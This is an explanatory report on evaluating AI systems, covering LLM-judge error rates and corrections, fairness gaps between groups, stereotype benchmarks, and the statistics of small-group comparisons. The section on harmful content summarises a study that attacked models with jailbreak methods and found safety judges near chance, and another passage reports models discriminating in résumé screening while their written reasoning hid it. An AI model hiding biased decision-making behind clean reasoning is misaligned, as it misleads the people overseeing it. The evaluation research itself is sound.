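Errors by automated judges can reverse a comparison between two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions from a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it scored 12.7 points lower on one judge's raw verdicts and 11.5 points lower on the other's. Both confidence intervals excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma.

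Correcting the scores with a single set of error rates for both models made the distortion worse, making Gemma appear 33 and 22 points behind. Lee and colleagues had shown that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's biology results violate that condition. A different correction, based on separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler's study is a single-author preprint, and the errors were milder on the maths questions he tested, but it is enough to show that one set of error rates can't be assumed to fit every system.

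### How accurate judges are on faithfulness

The 60% in the office's example is invented, but the direction of the error is realistic. Malin and colleagues' paper on combining faithfulness metrics cites several studies in which language models too often judged texts to be faithful.

Thakur and colleagues' results appear to fit that pattern. The researchers collected 6,742 human verdicts on whether a cited passage supported a sentence, using answers from 45 entries to a public competition. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge 56% of the time, on a three-level scale. It chose "no support" for 18% of the pairs, while the human judges chose it for 35%. But when another person reassessed 537 randomly sampled pairs, that person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges, so some of the model's apparent leniency may have been human error. GPT-4o also ranked the competing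 systems in much the same order as people did, so a judge can be useful for ranking even when many of its individual verdicts are disputed.

Newer judges do better on simpler decisions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast judged whether sources supported a system's claims. They agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims and with another on 80% to 90% of 102 different claims. The annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the more lenient annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on who labelled the claims.

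Error rates also depend on which model is the judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%.

People sometimes agree much more closely than this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs. An automated judge that disagrees with people who agree that closely is probably wrong. But when people disagree with each other, the office first has to decide what counts as support, because Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that someone has already settled such disputes.

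### How accurate judges are on harmful content

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The study attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests, using five methods, and had people rate thousands of the outputs for compliance. It then compared these ratings with the verdicts of four widely used safety judges. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, many of the judges performed close to chance. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's answers.

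These figures measure how the judges perform on doubtful cases, which determine the score when attacks rarely succeed. They don't show that safety judges in general do no better than chance, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged. That excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The four judges were also open models from 2024 or earlier.

By contrast, in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 matched two annotators on 96% and 95% of 100 examples, almost as often as the annotators matched each other (97%). The task was easier because the judge compared each response with a written summary of the unsafe answer that the testers expected. However, the judge returned no label for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted those as "false". This could lower the reported rate by up to 5 percentage points even if every label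 the judge did return was correct.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models recognise explicit harms such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Benefits advice is probably closer to finance, so a judge that has been accurate on weapons and hate speech may still miss a response that coaches someone to misreport their savings.

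### Self-preference and length

If a developer uses the same model to write answers and to judge them, the model may favour its own work. *UDA* (2025) compared the ratings that models gave their own answers with the ratings that other judges gave those answers. On one benchmark, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models heavily favoured their own answers and others judged theirs too harshly.

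The other judges may be wrong too, and a model that writes better answers than its rivals should give its own answers higher scores. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for confusing such legitimate preferences with bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude v2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo appeared to score their own answers higher, but the researchers warn that this pattern can't establish bias without human scores for quality. For each answer a model wrote, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a reference judgement of its quality from the model's own score and treats the remainder as self-preference. The bias seems real for some models, but its size and direction vary too much for a general correction.

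There is less evidence on how output length affects judge error. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a finding that attack success rates fall as outputs get longer, and make the plausible but unproven suggestion that judge error may vary with length. When Malin and colleagues used a language model to rate short answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.815 with people's. Most of the metrics they tried did worse on long answers. If an update makes the benefits assistant's answers longer, its score could change even though the guidance supports its claims as well as before.

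### What a human-labelled sample can fix

The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For the office, a representative sample means claims picked at random from the assistant's own answers. Planted errors are too easy to find. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector that scored 99.6% on a benchmark whose hallucinations came from a model told to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on two benchmarks with naturally occurring ones. The people who label the sample shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, people's labels exactly matched GPT-4o's 72% of the time when they saw its label first, compared with 56% when they didn't. Some of the increase may come from people deferring to the model, though the two conditions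 also covered different topics.

Adding more judges is a weaker remedy. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels.

The correction also magnifies the score's uncertainty, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. Suppose caseworkers label 500 random claims and find 447 supported and 53 unsupported, and the judge makes errors at the rates assumed earlier. Applying Lee and colleagues' formula to the 1,200-claim test gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.95. The 500 human labels alone give about 0.87 to 0.92. (Both calculations treat the claims as independent.) With a judge this lenient, the office would do better to publish the caseworkers' figure than the corrected one.

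If the judge were good enough to accept only 5% of unsupported claims, and it scored 12,000 claims, the same 500 labels would give the corrected score to within about 1.5 points either way, compared with 2.7 for the labels alone. The office could also save labelling by reusing the measured error rates when the assistant changes, but Fiedler's biology results show that this can go badly wrong. He recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing them across models, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to report judge performance for each system and each attack method. The office would therefore need a new batch of human labels whenever it switches to a new model, and a separate batch for each language if it wants to publish the gap between languages.

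## What does a performance gap between groups of people show?

A system with a high average score can still work badly for some of the people who use it. If only 5% of the benefits office's claimants write in Polish, the assistant could get half of their questions wrong and lose less than 3 points of overall accuracy. Disaggregated evaluation means calculating the same metric separately for each group, such as language groups, age groups, or men and women. The office's documentation gives the result of one such evaluation, "largest gap between language groups 6 points", but leaves out the groups' scores.

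### Difference, ratio and worst group

Suppose the assistant answers 98% of English questions and 96% of Polish questions correctly. The difference is only 2 points, but Polish speakers get wrong answers twice as often as English speakers, 4% of the time compared with 2%.

The difference and the ratio can move in opposite directions. If an update raises accuracy to 99.5% in English and 98% in Polish, the difference shrinks to 1.5 points, but Polish speakers now get four times as many errors as English speakers, even though both groups get fewer errors than before. The office could also report only the score of the worst-served group, which rises from 96% to 98%. Making the assistant worse for English speakers would reduce both the difference and the ratio, but it wouldn't improve this score.

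In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) say that researchers typically count a system as fair if every group's score is close enough to the overall average. One variant multiplies each group's gap from the average by the group's share of the population, because scores for small groups are so uncertain. Himmelreich and colleagues object that, with a tolerance of 1 point, a system could pass this test even if it gave only wrong answers to a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. They suggest checking instead whether every group gets at least a stated level of performance.

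That question seems more useful for the office. A gap of 6 points could mean faithfulness scores of 0.94 and 0.88, or of 0.66 and 0.60. In the second case, claimants shouldn't rely on the assistant in any language.

### Gender Shades and overlapping groups

The best-known disaggregated evaluation is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and reported the results for each combination of gender and skin tone. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified more than a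 fifth of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that publishing the gap pressured the companies named, although they may already have been working on the problem.

Separate results for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated the problem, because it was worst for darker-skinned women. But the number of overlapping groups grows quickly as more characteristics are considered. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Many of these groups would have few or no people in a typical test, so some apparent gaps would be due to chance.

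### Four rates from the same predictions

Whether there is a gap at all may depend on the metric. Suppose the assistant tells claimants whether they probably qualify for disability benefit. The office can calculate four rates for each group:

- The selection rate is the share of all claimants whom the assistant tells they qualify.
- The true-positive rate is the share of eligible claimants whom it tells they qualify.
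- The false-positive rate is the share of ineligible claimants whom it tells they qualify.
- Precision is the share of claimants told they qualify who really do.

Suppose that half of older claimants but only a fifth of younger ones are eligible, and that precision and the true-positive rate are both 80% in each group.

| | Older claimants | Younger claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
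| Eligible | 500 | 200 |
| Eligible and told they qualify | 400 | 160 |
| Ineligible but told they qualify | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An ineligible older claimant is four times as likely as an ineligible younger one to be wrongly told they are eligible. The office could truthfully report no gap, a 15-point gap or a 30-point gap from the same 2,000 answers.

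The unequal false-positive rates follow from the arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group that is eligible (the base rate), then

false-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true-positive rate

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for older claimants and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for younger claimants. When base rates differ, an assistant that makes any false-positive errors cannot have equal precision, true-positive rates and false-positive rates across the groups, unless it never identifies an eligible claimant. If the developer cut the false-positive rate for older claimants to 5% without losing any correct answers, their precision would rise to 94%, and the groups would differ in precision instead of false-positive rate.

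Fairness researchers call equal selection rates "demographic parity", equal true-positive and false-positive rates "equalized odds", and equal precision "predictive parity". An assistant that was right about every claimant would have selection rates of 50% and 20%, so the office could achieve demographic parity only by misinforming someone.

The office has to choose according to what people do with the answer. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a preprint that tests fairness audits on synthetic data, makes this argument for hospitals. When a program decides who gets extra support after discharge, a missed patient may be seriously harmed, while a false alarm mostly takes nurses' time, so the paper gives priority to the rate of missed cases in each group. Similarly, an eligible claimant who hears that she doesn't qualify may never apply, so the office should probably look first at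 the true-positive rate, unless claimants take a costly step, such as leaving a job, when told they qualify.

### Causes of a gap

Even with the right metric, comparing scores between groups doesn't prove that a system is fair or unfair. In the Google Research-led paper *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the best possible predictor, built from unlimited and representative data. Its average performance would still usually differ between groups, because groups differ in the outcomes it has to predict. For example, unequal living conditions make illness more common in some groups than in others, and a model of health outcomes will predict some patterns of illness less accurately.

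Their mathematics concerns yes-or-no predictions, but something similar can happen with a chat assistant. Suppose 96% of its claims are supported when the question is simple and 86% when it is complicated, whatever the language. If 20% of English questions and 80% of Polish questions are complicated, the scores are 94% for English and 88% for Polish. The different mix of questions accounts for the whole 6-point gap. A Polish speaker and an English speaker with the same question would get equally well-supported answers.

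Two groups can also get the same score when the system serves one of them worse. Suppose Polish speakers got worse answers than English speakers to both simple questions (95%) and complicated ones (75%), but only 5% of their questions were complicated. Their score would be 0.94, the same as for English speakers, so the documentation would show no gap.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend adding a controlled comparison to the ordinary one. The office would choose a factor that might explain the gap, such as question difficulty, and reweight the results for all claimants to match the mix of difficulty in Polish speakers' questions. It would then compare the reweighted score with the actual score for Polish speakers. In the example, where difficulty explains the whole gap, both scores are 0.88.

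Which factor to control for depends on how the groups came to differ. Sometimes the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same chance of the outcome. Comparing people with the same characteristics then removes the gap. In other cases, the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, as when a disease causes identical symptoms. Comparing people with the same outcome then removes the gap, but only if the model doesn't use group membership. Neither comparison is enough in most of the other situations Pfohl and colleagues analyse. They also tried the method on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. People's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap in predicting who earned over $50,000, but generally not the gap in predicting who had public health insurance.

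A controlled comparison can also hide a system's faults. Perhaps the assistant does poorly on complicated questions because the developer never tested any, and this affects Polish speakers most. Controlling for difficulty would remove the gap from the report. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that an arbitrarily poor model can pass such a test.

Selection bias is harder to fix. It arises when the people in the test data differ systematically from the people the system serves. Suppose the office checks the assistant's eligibility answers only for people who went on to file a claim, because only they have an official decision to check against. The assistant wrongly tells 100 eligible English speakers and 100 eligible Polish speakers that they don't qualify. Sixty of the English speakers get a second opinion from an advice centre and file anyway, but only ten of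 the Polish speakers do. The office finds 60 errors for English speakers and 10 for Polish speakers, and might conclude that Polish speakers get better service. Reweighting by difficulty wouldn't correct this, because the people who never filed aren't in the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that such comparisons may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how people entered the data.

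The recorded outcome may also be wrong. Roy and colleagues cite a widely used program that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because it used predicted health care spending as a measure of need. A test of how accurately such a program predicts spending could find no gap between the groups.

None of this is a good reason to keep gaps secret. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other US organisations ask for results by protected class, such as race, sex or disability, when AI is used in high-stakes fields. They mention benefits agencies among the public bodies already using such systems. A wrong answer can cost a claimant her rent money whether her language or the difficulty of her question caused the error. Publishing the raw gap lets people ask about the cause,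 and the office can publish the controlled comparison next to it.

### Questions about stereotypes

Language models often don't make yes-or-no decisions that can be compared between groups, so researchers also test them for stereotypes. A popular test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), from 2022. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that BBQ has 58,492 examples in nine social categories and that its content comes from a US context.

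*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a man and a woman have both dropped out of graduate school. The model is asked who decided to pursue a different career, and the options are the man, the woman and "unknown". With no further information, the right answer is "unknown". Another version adds that the man wants to marry and adopt children while the woman has a job opportunity, so the right answer is the woman. This version tests whether the model follows the evidence when it contradicts a stereotype.

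For the version without enough information, *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score as

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2*r* − 1)

where *r* is the stereotyped share of the answers that name a person. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers are equally common. The table shows two invented models, each with 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
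|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" (correct) | 90 | 40 |
| Stereotyped answers | 8 | 33 |
| Anti-stereotyped answers | 2 | 27 |
| Stereotyped share of named answers | 80% | 55% |
| Bias score | 6 | 6 |

The score is the number of extra stereotyped answers per 100 questions. A model that rarely guesses but strongly favours stereotypes when it does can get the same score as one that guesses constantly but favours them only slightly, so readers need the accuracy as well. Results also vary between runs, so *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which presents a Filipino version of the test, averages scores over 50 runs.

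A model can have a low bias score because it has learned to choose "unknown". *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that when models had a neutral option but chose a group instead, their choices were still heavily skewed. The paper also compared asking models yes-or-no questions about a single group or statement with making them choose between two. On a set of gender stereotypes from Reddit, ten open models had preference scores of roughly 0.02 to 0.16 when they considered the statements separately and 0.51 to 0.82 when they had to choose, on a scale where 0 is no preference and 1 is a complete one. The difference between the two ways of asking was no longer statistically significant when the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer.

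This suggests that the benefits assistant is safer answering one claimant's question than ranking claimants by how deserving they seem. Forced choices don't always favour the historically advantaged group, though, because the models favoured women in one of the tests, which offered people something desirable.

Stereotype tests are poor predictors of how models behave in more ordinary tasks. Jin and colleagues turned the BBQ scenarios into story openings and asked ten models to continue them. All ten produced more stereotyped than anti-stereotyped stories, but models with lower BBQ bias scores did not write less biased stories. The two measures were essentially unrelated in English and had a slightly negative relationship in Korean. The earlier *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three writing tasks: bedtime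 stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. Choosing the least biased of seven models by the short tests worked no better than choosing at random. Bias in one writing task was also mostly unrelated to bias in the others, so even a realistic test on stories may not help a benefits office much in predicting bias in its own work.

Newer models show a similar difference between tasks. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. Averaged over gender and race, bias scores were 1.48 on exam-style questions, 4.67 on explanations of terms and 27.23 on stories. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, still scored about 15 for gender and 17 for race on stories. These experiments show that a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence of unbiased writing, but they don't measure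 whether the writing harmed anyone.

### Prompts that differ only in a name

A paired-prompt test changes one detail that signals a person's group, usually a name, and keeps everything else the same. The method comes from studies of human employers. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

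The office could test the assistant by sending it the same question about rent from a claimant called Mary and a claimant called Lakisha. Since the question is identical, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the name, not from one group asking harder questions. The score is the difference in some outcome, such as how often the assistant encourages the claimant to apply. It corresponds to what NFHA calls disparate treatment, meaning different outputs for identical inputs.

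The measured gap can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on screening résumés, with instructions not to discriminate. The models showed little bias with simple prompts. When the prompt included a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. An office that tests a model with one-line questions could therefore miss a bias that appears once its own system prompt and guidance are added.

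The size of a gap also depends on which outcome is measured. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, had small models summarise identical résumés under names associated with different racial groups. A standard summary-quality score, based on word overlap with a reference, differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. But when another language model acted as a hiring manager using the summaries from Llama 2 7B, it chose white candidates for interview at a rate 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. The decisions were simulated, so the 5% isn't an estimate of what human managers would do. The result does show that summaries with similar quality scores can lead to unequal decisions, because the score didn't capture differences in tone and content that affected who was chosen.

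Averages can also hide unequal treatment when it helps a group in some cases and hurts it in others. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Average length varied between groups by less than one word, and average sentiment barely varied. But in a small number of summaries, changing the name noticeably changed how the model assessed the candidate's fit. No group consistently gained, so an audit of group averages could miss the problem, even though an applicant could lose an interview because of her name. To find such cases, the office would have to look at the largest differences between summaries of the same résumé under different names, as well as the average.

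Most paired prompts are invented, so it is hard to know how often the biases they expose occur in real conversations. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated replies to users with different names. A language model then judged whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. The study subtracted stereotypes that ran the opposite way, to allow for random variation. For gender, the rate was below 0.1% over random English prompts. It was higher for open-ended tasks, reaching more than 2% for stories from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judge's ratings matched people's well on gender but less well on race.

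These figures are reassuring for the models tested, but the researchers describe limits. They could not determine how the differences affected people. The test also changes only the name in a message, so it misses any bias triggered by the way people write. Researchers can test for that bias by writing the same request in two dialects, though someone has to confirm that both versions mean the same thing. Zollo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models performed worse on minority dialects.

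Some evidence suggests that a model's bias can influence the decisions of people who use its advice. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose job candidates with advice from a racially biased AI. They followed its preferences up to 90% of the time, whereas people without the AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. A caseworker who checks the assistant's answers may therefore fail to correct its bias.

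### Gaps between languages

To compare languages, evaluators can translate the same questions without changing their meaning. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) machine-translated BBQ into five languages to test GPT-4. This method takes little work, but any gap could come from the translation rather than the model. The translated questions are also still about stereotypes from the United States, which may be unfamiliar or unimportant to speakers of the other language.

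Writing new questions for each language solves that problem but makes the scores harder to compare. Jin and colleagues used a Korean version of BBQ with categories such as educational background and region of origin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest bias score of the ten models on English stories (0.10) and the second highest on Korean ones (0.24). Its English score varied a lot between runs, and the two sets of questions differ in content as well as language. Still, the English score would have given an office choosing this model little reason to expect a similar result in Korean. Neither study tested what happened to people who relied on the answers.

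The benefits office could investigate its 6-point gap with two tests. In one, professional translators would translate the same 200 questions into each language, and caseworkers who speak those languages would check the answers, so that errors by an automated judge couldn't create a gap. In the other, the caseworkers would score the answers to a random sample of real questions in each language and record how difficult each question was. If the gap appears with the translated questions, the assistant probably handles some languages worse than others. If it appears only with the real ones, the cause is more likely to be what claimants ask or how they write, and better guidance on the difficult topics might help more than a different model.

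## How much of a score or a gap could be chance?

If the benefits office repeated its language tests with new questions, the scores would change even if the assistant had not. A 6-point gap might become 3 points or 10. Before the office looks for the cause of a gap, it needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Different questions, different answers

Chance enters a score in two ways. The testers could have drawn other questions, some of them harder or easier. The assistant could also have answered the same questions differently, because language models choose their words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Their variances (variance is a measure of spread) add up:

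total variance = variance from the questions drawn + variance from the answers given

Testers can observe prediction noise by running the same test again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, and one agent still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. The change in temperature also affected how well some agents performed, and an agent that solved 31% of the tasks at its usual temperature solved only 20% at zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises testers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores.

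Rerunning a test on the same questions doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of questions. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents on 32 web applications, the average grades of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by only 0.001, while each model's grade varied by about 0.025 between runs. The variation between runs is enough to call the result a tie, but it doesn't include how much the grades would change with 32 other applications.

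Reruns can't replace new questions either. Suppose the office asks 50 questions in Polish, ten times each. Its 500 answers carry much less information than answers to 500 different questions would. Miller gives an example where questions range evenly from ones the system never gets right to ones it always does. Asking each question *K* times then leaves (1 + 2/*K*) ÷ 3 of the variance from asking each once. In that case, the office's score would be as precise as one from 125 questions asked once, and no number of repeats could raise that figure above 150.

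### The confidence interval for a score

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true rate that the score estimates. For a share *p* of *n* independent questions, each asked once, it is

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

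ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is 3.8 points, so the formula gives an interval of 76% to 90%. ISED reports 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval, a more careful method that includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced a score of 83. The interval includes 75% because a model with that true rate could plausibly score 83 by luck, but it excludes 90% because a model with that rate would rarely score so low.

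The two methods give similar results here, but they differ more for smaller tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that the simple formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually gives intervals that are much too narrow for those with fewer than a few hundred. If every answer passes, the formula gives a margin of zero, so a perfect score needs a different calculation.

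These intervals account only for chance. If the judge is too lenient, or the questions are unlike those claimants ask, the true rate can lie well outside the interval.

### The assistant's 6-point gap

Suppose caseworkers found 460 of 500 English answers correct and 43 of 50 Polish ones. The scores are 92% and 86%, which gives the published gap of 6 points. The standard error of a difference between two separate groups combines the standard errors of both scores:

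standard error of the gap = √(1.2² + 4.9²) = 5.1 points

The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about −4 to 16 points. Polish speakers may be getting much worse answers than English speakers, or slightly better ones. With a group of 50, this interval is approximate, and a method based on Wilson intervals gives about −2 to 18.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 Polish questions, so testing more English ones would hardly narrow the interval. If the office had split the same 550 questions evenly between the languages and got the same percentages, the interval would have been about 1 to 11 points. With 500 questions in each language, it would have been about 2 to 10. In both cases, the office could be fairly confident that the assistant did worse on the Polish questions, but it still wouldn't know why.

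### Why the largest gap misleads

The office's documentation reports the *largest* gap between language groups, which chance tends to inflate more than a gap between two groups chosen in advance. Suppose the assistant serves ten language groups equally well, with a true accuracy of 90% in each, and the office tests 100 questions per group. Each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Some groups will score above 90% and others below it by chance, and the largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The table shows the average size of that gap when there is no real difference between groups.

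| Number of groups, 100 questions each | Average gap between best and worst, by chance alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points |
| 5 | 7 points |
| 10 | 9 points |
| 20 | 11 points |

An assistant with no real gap between ten languages would therefore show a gap of about 9 points. If the office's 6-point gap came from a test like this, it would be smaller than chance usually produces. Adding languages to the test would also make the assistant appear less fair. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) examined several common summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest difference, and found that all of them overstate the true differences on average.

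The office can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by shuffling its own results. It would assign the 1,000 verdicts at random to ten groups of 100, record the gap between the best and worst groups, and repeat this several thousand times. It would then count how often the shuffled gap was at least as large as the real one. If true accuracy were 90% in every group, about one shuffle in twenty would give a gap of more than 13 points, so a smaller real gap would be weak evidence of a difference in accuracy.

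Roy and colleagues use a shuffling test of this kind in KAISEN, their set of fairness audits for medical prediction models. They also correct for the number of comparisons, because an auditor who checks many characteristics will find some statistically significant gaps by chance.

### The smallest gap a test could detect

A test of 50 people can also easily miss a real gap. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no problem for at least three reasons: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. The audit's output looks the same in all three cases.

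The office can check for the last of these by calculating the smallest true gap that its test would have detected 80% of the time, the conventional threshold. That gap is about 2.8 standard errors. If accuracy is around 90%, it comes to about 12 points for a test with 500 English and 50 Polish questions. The same test would detect a true gap of 6 points only about a quarter of the time. To detect a 6-point gap 80% of the time, the office would need roughly 390 questions in each language, and for a 3-point gap it would need four times as many.

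Roy and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated patients. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant in any of the 16 diseases. But the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 33 points between age groups, so it could not rule out a serious disparity. For 12 of the 15 characteristics they tested, the observed gap was smaller than the test could reliably detect.

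A metric may depend on far fewer cases than the group contains. A true-positive rate counts only eligible claimants, so if a test includes 1,000 younger claimants and 200 are eligible, the rate for that group is based on 200 cases. In the medical simulation, splitting patients by race into five groups left about nine positive cases in the smallest group. The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security (27 points against 19), but it was statistically significant for fewer diseases (11 against 16).

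The simulation also showed what can happen when an audit examines the wrong features. One diagnostic, meant to identify disparities caused by the model itself, classified all 144 cases correctly when the researchers specified the right data columns. When they specified the wrong columns, it identified none of 48 such disparities and gave no warning. The arithmetic of small groups applies to real audits too, but these figures don't show how often real audits fail.

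When a group is small, whether a system is judged fair may depend on who has the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who considers a system fair unless the data show that some group falls below a minimum standard, and a pessimist, who considers it fair only if the data show that every group is above the standard. Suppose the office's standard is 80% accuracy and 43 of 50 Polish answers are correct. Their method gives a range of 78% to 94%, so the assistant passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. With 430 of 500 correct, the lower limit rises to 83%, and the assistant passes both.

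The pessimist's rule seems better for a benefits office because it gives the developer a reason to test more questions in Polish. Under the optimist's rule, the easiest way to pass is to test very few of them.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Himmelreich and colleagues count thousands of possible overlapping groups, and no office could find 390 test questions for each. Statisticians can instead combine a small group's results with an estimate based on the other groups' results.

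Suppose the assistant's average accuracy across many languages is 92%, and the true scores for individual languages typically differ from it by about 3 points. Polish scored 86% on 50 questions, with a standard error of 4.9 points. The weight on Polish speakers' own score would be

3² ÷ (3² + 4.9²) = 0.27

The combined estimate moves 27% of the way from 92% to 86%, to about 90%. If the 86% came from 500 questions, the estimate would move 79% of the way, to about 87%. The method pulls a group's score less towards the average when the score is based on more questions.

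*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version for overlapping groups. To estimate how well a system serves older women, for example, the method also uses the system's results for older people and for women. The data determine how much weight each source gets. The method can also combine results from several organisations that use the same model. They need to share only each group's average score and size, so benefits offices could use the method without exchanging claimants' messages.

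In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained a model on California census data to predict income, and treated each of 50 other US states and territories as a separate client. With a tenth of the available data, sharing information roughly halved the typical error of the group estimates relative to each group's own average. It made the estimates less accurate for only two of the 50 clients.

The drawback is that the method makes groups look more alike. In the Polish example, it shrinks the gap between Polish speakers and the average from 6 points to less than 2, which is misleading if the assistant really does serve them unusually badly. Khodak and colleagues warn that such estimates can make a system seem fairer than it is, and recommend looking at confidence intervals too. The office should also publish the raw counts, so that readers can see that the 90% figure relies on only 50 Polish questions.

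### Two systems on the same questions

The office may also want to know whether an update has improved the assistant. ISED compares a model that scores 83 out of 100 with one that scores 87, and notes that their confidence intervals overlap, so there may be no reason to think the second is better. But overlap is a cautious test. If each score has a margin of 7 points, the intervals overlap until the scores are 14 points apart, even though a difference of about 10 points is more than chance would usually produce.

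When both systems answer the same questions, the office can judge even better whether a gap could be chance by comparing the systems question by question. Suppose the old assistant gets 415 of 500 questions right (83%) and the new one gets 435 (87%).

| | New assistant right | New assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant right | 400 | 15 |
| Old assistant wrong | 35 | 50 |

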